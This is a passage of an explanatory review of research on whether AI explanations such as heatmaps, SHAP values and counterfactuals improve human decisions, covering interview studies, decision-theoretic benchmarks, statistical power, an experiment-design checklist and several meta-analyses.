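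Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail. Five were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. In every case, the organisation judged its explanations by a mathematical criterion. For the loan officers, it was completeness, which measures whether the scores for the features add up to the model's output. An explanation can meet that criterion without helping loan officers make better decisions.

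Several obstacles kept explanations from reaching the people who used the models or were affected by them. Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a user waited, and others could reveal private information from the training data. Organisations also tended to treat experts' opinions as the correct explanation, and in some, an expert reviewed each explanation before users saw it. Expert review is a sensible way to find faults in a model, since a strange explanation may mean that the model relies on something it shouldn't. But if a company keeps only the explanations that agree with its experts, it is choosing them for their plausibility, and users will see fewer of the explanations from which they might have noticed a fault.

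Some organisations had no clear purpose for explanations. One research scientist said that executives strongly promoted them and that in some places they had become a formality. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a one-day meeting of academics, lawyers, policymakers and people from industry, held partly because these groups had no shared language for discussing what explanations should do.

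The interviews give a realistic picture of what organisations were doing, which no experiment could. They can't show that explanations improved anyone's work, because they rely on what people said and don't compare teams doing the same job with and without explanations. Many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most. The interviews also took place before large language models were widely used, and the balance between engineers and other users may have changed since then.

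### Learning from decisions at work

An experiment that lasts half an hour can't show what people learn over months of using a system. They might learn which explanations to ignore, or stop reading them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that people in most experiments don't find out whether each decision was right, which is an important part of learning. Among 74 earlier studies, explanations tended to go with better results when people received this feedback and with worse results when they didn't. None of those studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain this pattern.

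A dermatologist may never find out what happened to a mole they left alone, so they would learn about the AI's false alarms much sooner than about the cancers it missed.

Field experiments and records of real decisions can capture this kind of experience, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, recommends combining the two. A trial's result can depend on how people respond to the algorithm during the trial, so it may not hold if the algorithm later raises more false alarms and advisers stop relying on it. Detailed records can help explain such changes. In MAAPS, the advising study that supplied the data, advisers documented what they did and wrote comments on their meetings with students.

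The MAAPS records don't include what the algorithm recommended or how advisers used it, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser followed a recommendation, overrode it or never looked at it. A study of explanations at work would also need to record which explanation the system showed each person, and ideally whether they opened it.

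## What a study's design allows it to show

Experimenters know what their AI recommended, unlike researchers who rely on the college-advising records, but they often don't know how well anyone could have done with the information on the screen. If people score 70% both with and without explanations, the explanations may be useless, or 70% may be the best score anyone could have got. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and several colleagues have used decision theory to tell these possibilities apart.

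### The best possible score

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) breaks a decision problem into parts. The *state* is what people are unsure of, such as whether a review is fake. The *signal* is all the relevant information they see, including the AI's prediction. The *action* is what they choose to do, and the *payoff* is a score for each combination of action and state.

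If researchers also know how often each signal occurs with each state, they can calculate the average payoff of an ideal agent, one that knows those frequencies and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This average is the *rational benchmark*, and people with the same information can beat it only by luck.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give these payoffs for deciding whether to take an umbrella:

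| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −50 |
| Leave it at home | −100 | 0 |

Suppose it rains on 30% of days (the weather and the forecast are invented). Without a forecast, always taking the umbrella loses an average of 0.7 × 50 = 35 points a day, and always leaving it loses 0.3 × 100 = 30. The ideal agent therefore leaves it at home and averages −30 points, which is the *rational baseline*.

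Now add an AI forecast that is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. When it predicts rain, the chance of rain is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%$$

and when it predicts a dry day, the chance is about 10%. With these payoffs, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above one in three, so the ideal agent follows the forecast. It carries the umbrella for nothing on 14% of days and gets wet on 6%:

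$$\text{benchmark} = -(0.14 \times 50) - (0.06 \times 100) = -13$$

A participant who averages −13 has made no mistakes, even though one decision in five turned out badly. A researcher who compared that average with a perfect score would wrongly conclude that the participant had plenty of room to improve. Explaining the forecast can raise people's average by at most 2 points if they already average −15 with the forecast alone, but by as much as 15 if they average −28.

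People can fall short of the benchmark in several ways. They may have the wrong idea of how often it rains, misread the forecast, give it too much or too little weight, or judge the chance of rain correctly and still choose badly. An explanation might fix one of these problems without affecting the others. Hullman and colleagues suggest asking participants for probabilities as well as choices, which would help to identify the problem.

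### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that most explanations are worthless to an ideal agent. Let $X$ be everything the agent can see about a case, including all of the model's inputs, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's prediction. If the explanation $Z$ is calculated from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, then

$$R(X, \hat{Y}, Z) = R(X, \hat{Y})$$

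where $R$ is the ideal agent's average payoff with the information in brackets.

An explanation can't change how well an agent is able to do, because an agent who has it can ignore it and one who doesn't can work it out from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$. A heatmap of a chest X-ray, for example, contains nothing about the patient that isn't already in the X-ray. If heatmaps help radiologists, it must be because radiologists overlook details in the X-ray, don't know what they mean or lack the time to study them.

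This proof needs strong assumptions, including an ideal agent that knows exactly how every possible X-ray relates to disease. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that such an agent has no use for the AI's prediction either. Real people often benefit from predictions, so the proof is no reason to expect explanations to fail. "Human limits" here includes ordinary ignorance, and someone who knows nothing about fake reviews might well learn something from highlighted words.

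The agent must also be able to see whatever went into the explanation. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judges couldn't read the story, so the debaters' quotations gave them new evidence that even an ideal agent would have found useful.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent knows the model. This assumption matters when the question is, for example, whether a model relies on a hospital's tag in an X-ray. Two models could make the same prediction for the same X-ray but have different heatmaps, so a heatmap could inform an agent who had seen only the X-ray and the prediction, but would add nothing for one who had the model and could calculate the heatmap. The assumption makes the result less relevant to finding faults in models than to decisions about patients or reviews.

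A doctor may also know things about a patient that researchers can't list. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose using the doctor's unaided decisions as a stand-in for this knowledge. If an ideal agent could do better with those decisions and the model's inputs than with the inputs alone, the doctor must know something that the inputs don't include.

They also use their analysis to reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify an answer. Telling people that a model is often wrong doesn't verify any particular answer, but it could lead them to use their own knowledge better. This is a good reply to the strict version of the claim, though it doesn't show how often such explanations help in practice.

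### Was there anything left to explain?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two experiments to find out how much explanations could have added. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, people who saw only the AI's prediction achieved about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that an ideal agent could have made, so explanations had a lot of room to help. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), but random highlights raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

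In Bansal and colleagues' experiments on beer and book reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman write that their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, and grouping similar reviews to estimate the benchmark required some judgement.

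Guo, Wu and colleagues tested a related idea on new data in a preregistered experiment. 421 online participants estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then saw an AI's estimates and revised their own. The researchers had disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people couldn't make much use of them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could understand, but both were about equally accurate.

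One group of participants saw no explanation, another saw SHAP values, and a third saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. With the AI that used all six facts, people's average percentage error fell by 6.0 points with no explanation, 5.9 with ordinary SHAP values and 6.9 with the highlights.

This advantage for the highlights appeared with only one of the two AIs, though the abstract presents it as reliable. With the other AI, errors fell by 5.3 points with the highlights and by 6.0 on average across all three conditions, which implies a drop of about 6.3 without the highlights. So highlights may help when the AI has information that people lack and do some harm when it doesn't. The researchers built that difference in information into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

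### Following the AI too often, or at the wrong times

A benchmark can also show what kind of mistake people make with advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as how often people follow the AI when it disagrees with them. They distinguish *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

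Suppose that someone disagrees with an AI about 100 photographs, each with two possible answers. Half of the photographs are sharp, and the AI is right about 45 of those 50. The other half are blurred, and it is right about only 15 of those (all of these numbers are invented). An ideal agent would follow the AI on the sharp photographs and the person on the blurred ones:

| | Followed the AI | Correct |
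|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 50 | 80 |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Follows the AI in a random half of cases | 50 | 50 |

Someone who always follows the AI loses 20 correct answers by relying on it too much. Someone who follows it in a random half of cases loses 30, even though they rely on it exactly as often as the ideal agent does. Warning the second person to be more sceptical wouldn't help, because they need to know which photographs to be sceptical about.

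When Guo and colleagues applied this to Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, they found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats each observed outcome as something an ideal agent could have foreseen, which exaggerates how well anyone could have done. They report that a more cautious calculation supports the same conclusions.

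### What a null result from 50 people means

Even when there is room for improvement, a small experiment can easily miss it. The number of people needed in each group depends on the standardised mean difference, $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. That chance is called the test's *power*.

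| True difference ($d$) | People needed per group | Power with 50 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1,940 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 390 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 98% |

An experiment with 50 people per group would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about five times in six. Even if the two groups' averages were equal, the 95% interval would run from −0.39 to +0.39 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the explanations could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to about 4 points. A null result from 50 people per group is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but gives very little information about a small one. To rule out differences of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, the researchers would need about 190 people per group, even if they observed no difference.

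Significant results from small experiments also tend to be exaggerated. With 50 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.39 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about twice the true size. With 20 people per group, as in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, only differences above about 0.6 reach significance.

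Researchers can also get more precise estimates by asking each person more questions, though this helps only up to a point. Testing everyone in both conditions also improves precision, but practice in the first condition may affect how people perform in the second.

Few researchers seem to do this calculation before they start. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis.

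### Unclear goals and low stakes

Participants can't make the best decision if nobody explains what counts as a good one. In an example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. By that rule, a doctor should do a biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 50%. A doctor who hasn't been told the rule may reasonably think that missing a cancer is far worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor then follows AI warnings that are probably false alarms, the researchers would call it overreliance.

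Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave all participants enough information to work out the best decision, and another 3 did so in some conditions. At least 14 studies paid participants the same amount however well they did.

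Hullman and colleagues argue against leaving the payoffs vague, which some researchers might prefer so that people behave as they would in real life. They say that people in an experiment don't have their real-life goals, so without clear payoffs they will make different guesses about what the researchers want.

Hullman and colleagues' standard can be too strict. In a hypothetical study of flight bookings, people see an AI's prediction of whether a flight will be late, along with the probability that the prediction is right given the details of the flight. Hullman and colleagues object that this probability doesn't take the prediction itself into account. But if the model always makes the same prediction from the same details, taking the prediction into account wouldn't change the probability.

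They also accept that a randomised experiment can show that one group did better than another even when the payoffs are unclear. But in that case it can't show that people decided badly given what they knew. Their criticism therefore weakens claims about overreliance more than simple comparisons of accuracy with and without explanations.

The flight study also illustrates low stakes. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each wrong decision about 20 flights, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who follows every prediction loses $2. Studying every flight, catching half of the AI's errors and never wrongly overruling it would save them only $1. The stakes in real experiments can be even lower. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment with distorted photographs, people earned an average of £0.81 for their performance, on top of £1 for taking part. A doctor seeing a patient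 usually has far more reason to check the AI's advice.

Online workers can also paste a question into a chatbot. The "person alone" score would then partly measure another AI, and people in every group might have help the researchers don't know about. Pasting is easiest with written questions, such as LSAT problems or factual claims, and harder when people have only a few seconds to answer. The problem mainly affects experiments run after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

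### Unrepresentative tasks

Researchers often make an AI wrong more often than usual, because they need enough errors to study. This can greatly change the apparent value of an explanation. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, the fictional AI Theta was wrong half the time, and adding explanations to its answers raised people's overall accuracy by about 3 points. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about 9 points:

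$$0.9\,(78.2 - 67.2) + 0.1\,(17.2 - 21.8) \approx 9.4$$

People who notice many errors may become more suspicious, so they might not respond in the same way. Hullman and colleagues found a related fault in several studies, in which researchers told people how accurate the AI was on its usual test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

Sessions are also usually too short for people to learn much. In the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues examined, the typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes about six mistakes in 30 cases, which is hardly enough to learn what kind of case it gets wrong, even with feedback. Ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in at least one condition, but only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed during the session.

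In other experiments, people have almost nothing to add to the AI. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's results, an ideal agent that could choose between the person's judgement and the AI's did only slightly better than one that always followed the AI. Explanations could have made people much more accurate on this task, but even then people could have beaten the AI only slightly. Failing to achieve complementary performance on such a task is therefore weak evidence against explanations.

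### Too many outcomes and weak comparisons

An experimenter who measures accuracy, speed, confidence, trust and satisfaction on two tasks has ten chances to find a benefit. If explanations have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Readers can allow for this if the researchers report all ten results, but not if they report only the significant one. Preregistration, which means publishing the planned analysis before collecting data, makes such selective reporting much easier to spot.

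If people prefer a new explanation to a clearly worse one, that doesn't show that the new explanation is good. According to Suh and colleagues, many of the papers that tested explanations on people relied on this kind of comparison. They asked participants to choose between the new method's explanation and one that was clearly worse, such as one with grammatical errors or logical flaws.

### A checklist for new experiments

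1. Tell participants the payoffs, and how accurate the AI is on the cases they will see.
2. Run a pilot without explanations and compare the results with the rational benchmark, to check that there is something to gain.
3. To test for complementary performance, choose a task where people know something that the AI doesn't.
4. Include a prediction-only condition and, if possible, a group that sees a meaningless explanation. If people do the task twice, have another group repeat it without explanations.
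5. Decide on the smallest improvement that would matter, and recruit enough people to detect it.
6. Pay people by the same rule that you use to score them, and pay enough to make checking the AI worthwhile.
7. Test some people in person if a chatbot could do the task.
8. Report results separately for right and wrong advice, and recalculate the total for the AI's normal accuracy.
9. Give people the practice and feedback that real users would get, and report how their performance changes over time.
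10. Preregister one main outcome, then report every outcome with its interval and the number of people in each group.

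## Meta-analyses of the experiments

An experiment with 50 people per group will usually miss a small benefit, but thirty such experiments together might reveal it. A *meta-analysis* combines many studies to estimate an average effect and how much it varies between studies. At least three meta-analyses cover experiments on decisions made with AI advice, and none finds that adding explanations helps people much more than showing them the AI's prediction alone.

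### How the pooling works

Some tasks are harder than others, and people's scores spread more widely on some than on others. The first step is therefore to convert each result to a standardised mean difference. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* supplies two examples. On census records, people who saw rules explaining the AI's predictions were right 73.0% of the time, and people who saw only the predictions were right 70.0% of the time. The standard deviation in each group was about 10.6 points, so

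$$d = \frac{73.0-70.0}{10.6} \approx 0.28$$

When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, those who saw rules did worse (60.0% against 63.9%), which gives a $d$ of −0.55.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined these two results with nine others. (Schemmer also led the later hotel-review experiment on appropriate reliance.) They gave more weight to more precise results:

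$$\bar{d} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance in result $i$ due to chance, which is smaller in larger studies, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between studies. The census result came from 50 people per group and has a $v$ of about 0.04. Another result from Zhang and colleagues, with nine people per group, has a $v$ of about 0.23. Without $\tau^2$, the larger study would count nearly six times as much as the smaller one. Schemmer and colleagues estimated $\tau^2$ at 0.07, which reduces the ratio to less than three. A smaller ratio makes sense because, if explanations help on some tasks and hurt on others, even an enormous experiment measures the effect only on its own task.

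Researchers call these real differences between studies *heterogeneity*, and often measure them with

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

where $k$ is the number of results and $Q$ is a measure of how far they lie from the average, allowing for their precision. If only chance separated the results, $Q$ would be about $k-1$. For the 11 results it was 23.24, so $I^2$ is 57%, meaning that more than half of the variation is probably real.

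A *prediction interval* estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would fall, so it shows how big the differences between studies are, which $I^2$ does not measure. The average of the 11 results was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, but the prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could do a fair amount of harm or good on a new task.

### Compared with what?

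*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues used. These articles report 33 studies in which people chose between right and wrong answers. Haag rejected 82 other articles because they had no suitable control group, and eight because their authors didn't supply the standard deviations.

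Both meta-analyses made two comparisons. In one, the control group had no help from the AI, and in the other it had the AI's advice without an explanation.

| | Control group | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | No AI | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | No AI | 38 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI without explanation | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
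| Haag | AI without explanation | 68 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Haag's effect of 0.52 is a gain of about 5 points and the effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 1 point. Only the smaller effect estimates what explanations add, because the larger one includes the benefit of the AI's answers.

Schemmer and colleagues also report that AI help with explanations was more effective for text (0.72) than for tables of facts such as census records (0.01). But the control groups again had no AI, so the difference may have nothing to do with explanations. The result for tables also comes from only two articles.

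The meta-analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as one, whereas Haag allowed the control group to see confidence scores. Two of Schemmer and colleagues' 11 results therefore test confidence scores rather than explanations in the usual sense, and one of these, from an experiment on recognising dog breeds, has the largest weight of the 11. Leaving both out and keeping the other weights the same would raise the average only slightly, to about 0.09.

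Their definition also excluded Bansal and colleagues' experiments from the second comparison, because everyone who had the AI's help in those experiments saw its confidence. Haag did include Bansal and colleagues' work. (Haag's appendix wrongly describes their explanations as improving on the AI's advice alone, but the average depends on people's scores and not on this description.)

### How solid is the 0.09?

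Haag's average stays between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever single result is left out. The effect varies across results, with an $I^2$ of 50%. If the results were all about equally precise, the published figures would imply a prediction interval of very roughly −0.35 to 0.5.

Haag found that removing the five most unusual results cut $I^2$ to 15%, and concluded that a few studies cause most of the heterogeneity. But removing the most extreme results will always make the rest look more consistent. Those five may also be the most interesting, if they come from tasks where explanations made a difference.

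The confidence interval is probably a little too narrow. The 68 results come from at most 33 studies, since many studies tested several explanations. Haag divided each control group among the explanations it was compared with, so no participant was counted more than once. However, the degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated the 68 results as independent. Three explanations tested on the same task with the same AI are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than three separate experiments. The interval starts at 0.01, so correcting for this could easily make it include zero.

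Haag also rated each study's *risk of bias*, which is the risk that its methods distorted its result, using a standard tool for randomised trials. The most common concern was that researchers hadn't explained how they assigned people to groups or checked that the groups were similar at the start. Others were that they had excluded participants after the experiment began, or could have chosen which results to report. Haag rated the risk as low in 17 studies, moderate ("some concerns") in 12 and high in 4. The estimated benefit of adding an explanation to the AI's advice rose with the risk:

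| Risk of bias | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The three groups differ significantly (p = .02). Haag also calls the middle result significant (p = .02), but that can't be right if its interval includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant.

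Haag infers that the true benefit is probably even smaller than 0.09. This is plausible, but there were only four high-risk studies, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having tasks better suited to explanations. The trend was also reversed in the comparison with no AI, where the average was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, although that difference could be chance. Excluding the high-risk studies made the benefit statistically non-significant but lowered it only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07. With or without those studies, the data suggest that the average benefit is between zero and about 0.16.

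Another worry is that researchers may publish small experiments only when explanations help, which would make small studies report larger benefits than big ones. Haag tested for this pattern and found no sign of it.

### Types of explanation

Haag compared explanations with AI advice alone and found an average effect of 0.11 for feature attributions (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for similar cases (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attributions is significantly different from zero. The three averages don't differ significantly from one another (p = .49), so they don't show that feature attributions work best.

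Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the intervals are too wide to support this. Showing people similar cases could be twice as helpful as showing them feature attributions, or it could be harmful. The categories are also broad. Haag grouped rules such as Anchors with counterfactuals, although rules describe what keeps a prediction the same and counterfactuals describe what would change it.

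Haag favors *cognitive fit theory*, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain why people do better with graphs on some tasks and tables on others. According to this theory, people perform well when information comes in a form that suits the task, and otherwise have to spend effort converting it. A counterfactual might then help someone exploring how a system behaves but distract someone who has to classify reviews quickly. The meta-analysis didn't test this, because nobody had measured how well each explanation suited its task.

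### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) studied complementary performance using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Some of the AI systems gave explanations and some didn't.

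People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). This may be too high, because tests suggested that researchers were more likely to publish studies where the AI helped. But people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall did not differ significantly between the 142 results with explanations (0.25) and the 228 without (0.21).

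This is consistent with Haag's small positive effect, because Haag compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's advice, rather than with the better of the person and the AI. An explanation can make people more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone.

The similarity of 0.25 and 0.21 also doesn't show that explanations are useless. Haag compared groups within an experiment, where everyone had the same task and usually the same AI. Vaccaro and colleagues compared systems that gave explanations with systems that didn't, largely across different experiments. If researchers tend to add explanations on harder tasks, for example, that could hide a benefit. Their comparison is also imprecise. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the effect of explanations could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, a range that includes Haag's 0.09.

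Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to which partner is better at the task. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54, and when people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46. One experiment they describe used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
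|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern would probably appear even if it weren't. When people are better than the AI, the combination only has to beat people alone, and people usually do better with AI advice than without it. When the AI is better, the combination has to beat the AI alone, which is much harder.

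The results also varied a great deal ($I^2$ was 98%). Among decision tasks that researchers scored by accuracy, the combination did worse than the better partner in 175 results and better in 140. A hospital would therefore learn very little from the average of −0.23 about whether its doctors should use a particular AI.

### Which tasks heatmaps help with

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, sorted 68 studies of heatmaps by what people had to do. The review didn't calculate an average effect, because an average across all tasks is not much use if explanations help with some and not with others. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without heatmaps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm. These add up to more than 47 because many studies had different results for different conditions or measures.

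Such counts are cruder than a meta-analysis. A study with a benefit in one condition out of six counts the same as a study with a benefit in all six, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. The pattern across tasks is more informative:

- People benefited most consistently when they were looking for a bias or bug in the AI, such as a classifier that relies on the background of a photograph.
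- Heatmaps did not help people understand why an AI confused two similar categories, such as two species of fox.
- When people had to classify the images themselves, heatmaps rarely helped, whether the images were everyday objects, birds or medical scans. Two studies did report benefits on everyday objects, but only in comparison with random guessing or randomly chosen parts of the picture.
- Heatmaps did help people learn to tell similar categories apart. They saw the heatmaps as feedback during training and were more accurate in a later test.

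Müller is perhaps a little generous about how well explanations help people find biases, because Müller counts Adebayo and colleagues' experiments as successes even though people who saw heatmaps in them still didn't fully reject the faulty models.

Heatmaps tended to help people judge the AI mostly when it was wrong, since a heatmap could show that the AI had relied on the wrong area of the image. But when people had to classify the image, heatmaps tended to help only if the AI was right. A heatmap for a wrong answer can draw attention to the wrong part of the image, and in one study medical experts who saw heatmaps diagnosed disease in healthy images.

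A heatmap seems most useful when people need to know where to look. Experienced chess players chose better moves with one type of heatmap, although they chose worse moves with two other types. Factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' experiment also needed to know where to look when they checked circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps did not help people guess a person's age from a photograph, a task in which they already know to look at the face.

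### What the averages leave out

The meta-analyses include almost no written explanations from language models. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, and Haag included only feature attributions, counterfactuals (with rules) and similar cases. The average of 0.09 is therefore least informative about explanations like GPT-5's comments on LSAT questions, which accompanied a 24-point gain in Cohen and colleagues' small experiment.

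Haag analyzed only accuracy, so the averages can't show whether explanations made people follow more wrong advice. Haag also couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy changed the effect of explanations, because most studies either didn't report the necessary information or were too alike.

Haag also left out 15 articles in which people predicted the model's output, and experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. Leaving out those experiments avoids confusing the effect of explanations with the effect of practice, but it also excludes designs like those of the dermatology studies.

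Finally, the averages provide little evidence about learning. Haag excluded 19 articles because participants did not have explanations during the task, including some where they saw explanations only afterwards, to prepare for the next task. People used heatmaps in a similar way in the category-learning studies, where Müller found consistent benefits.
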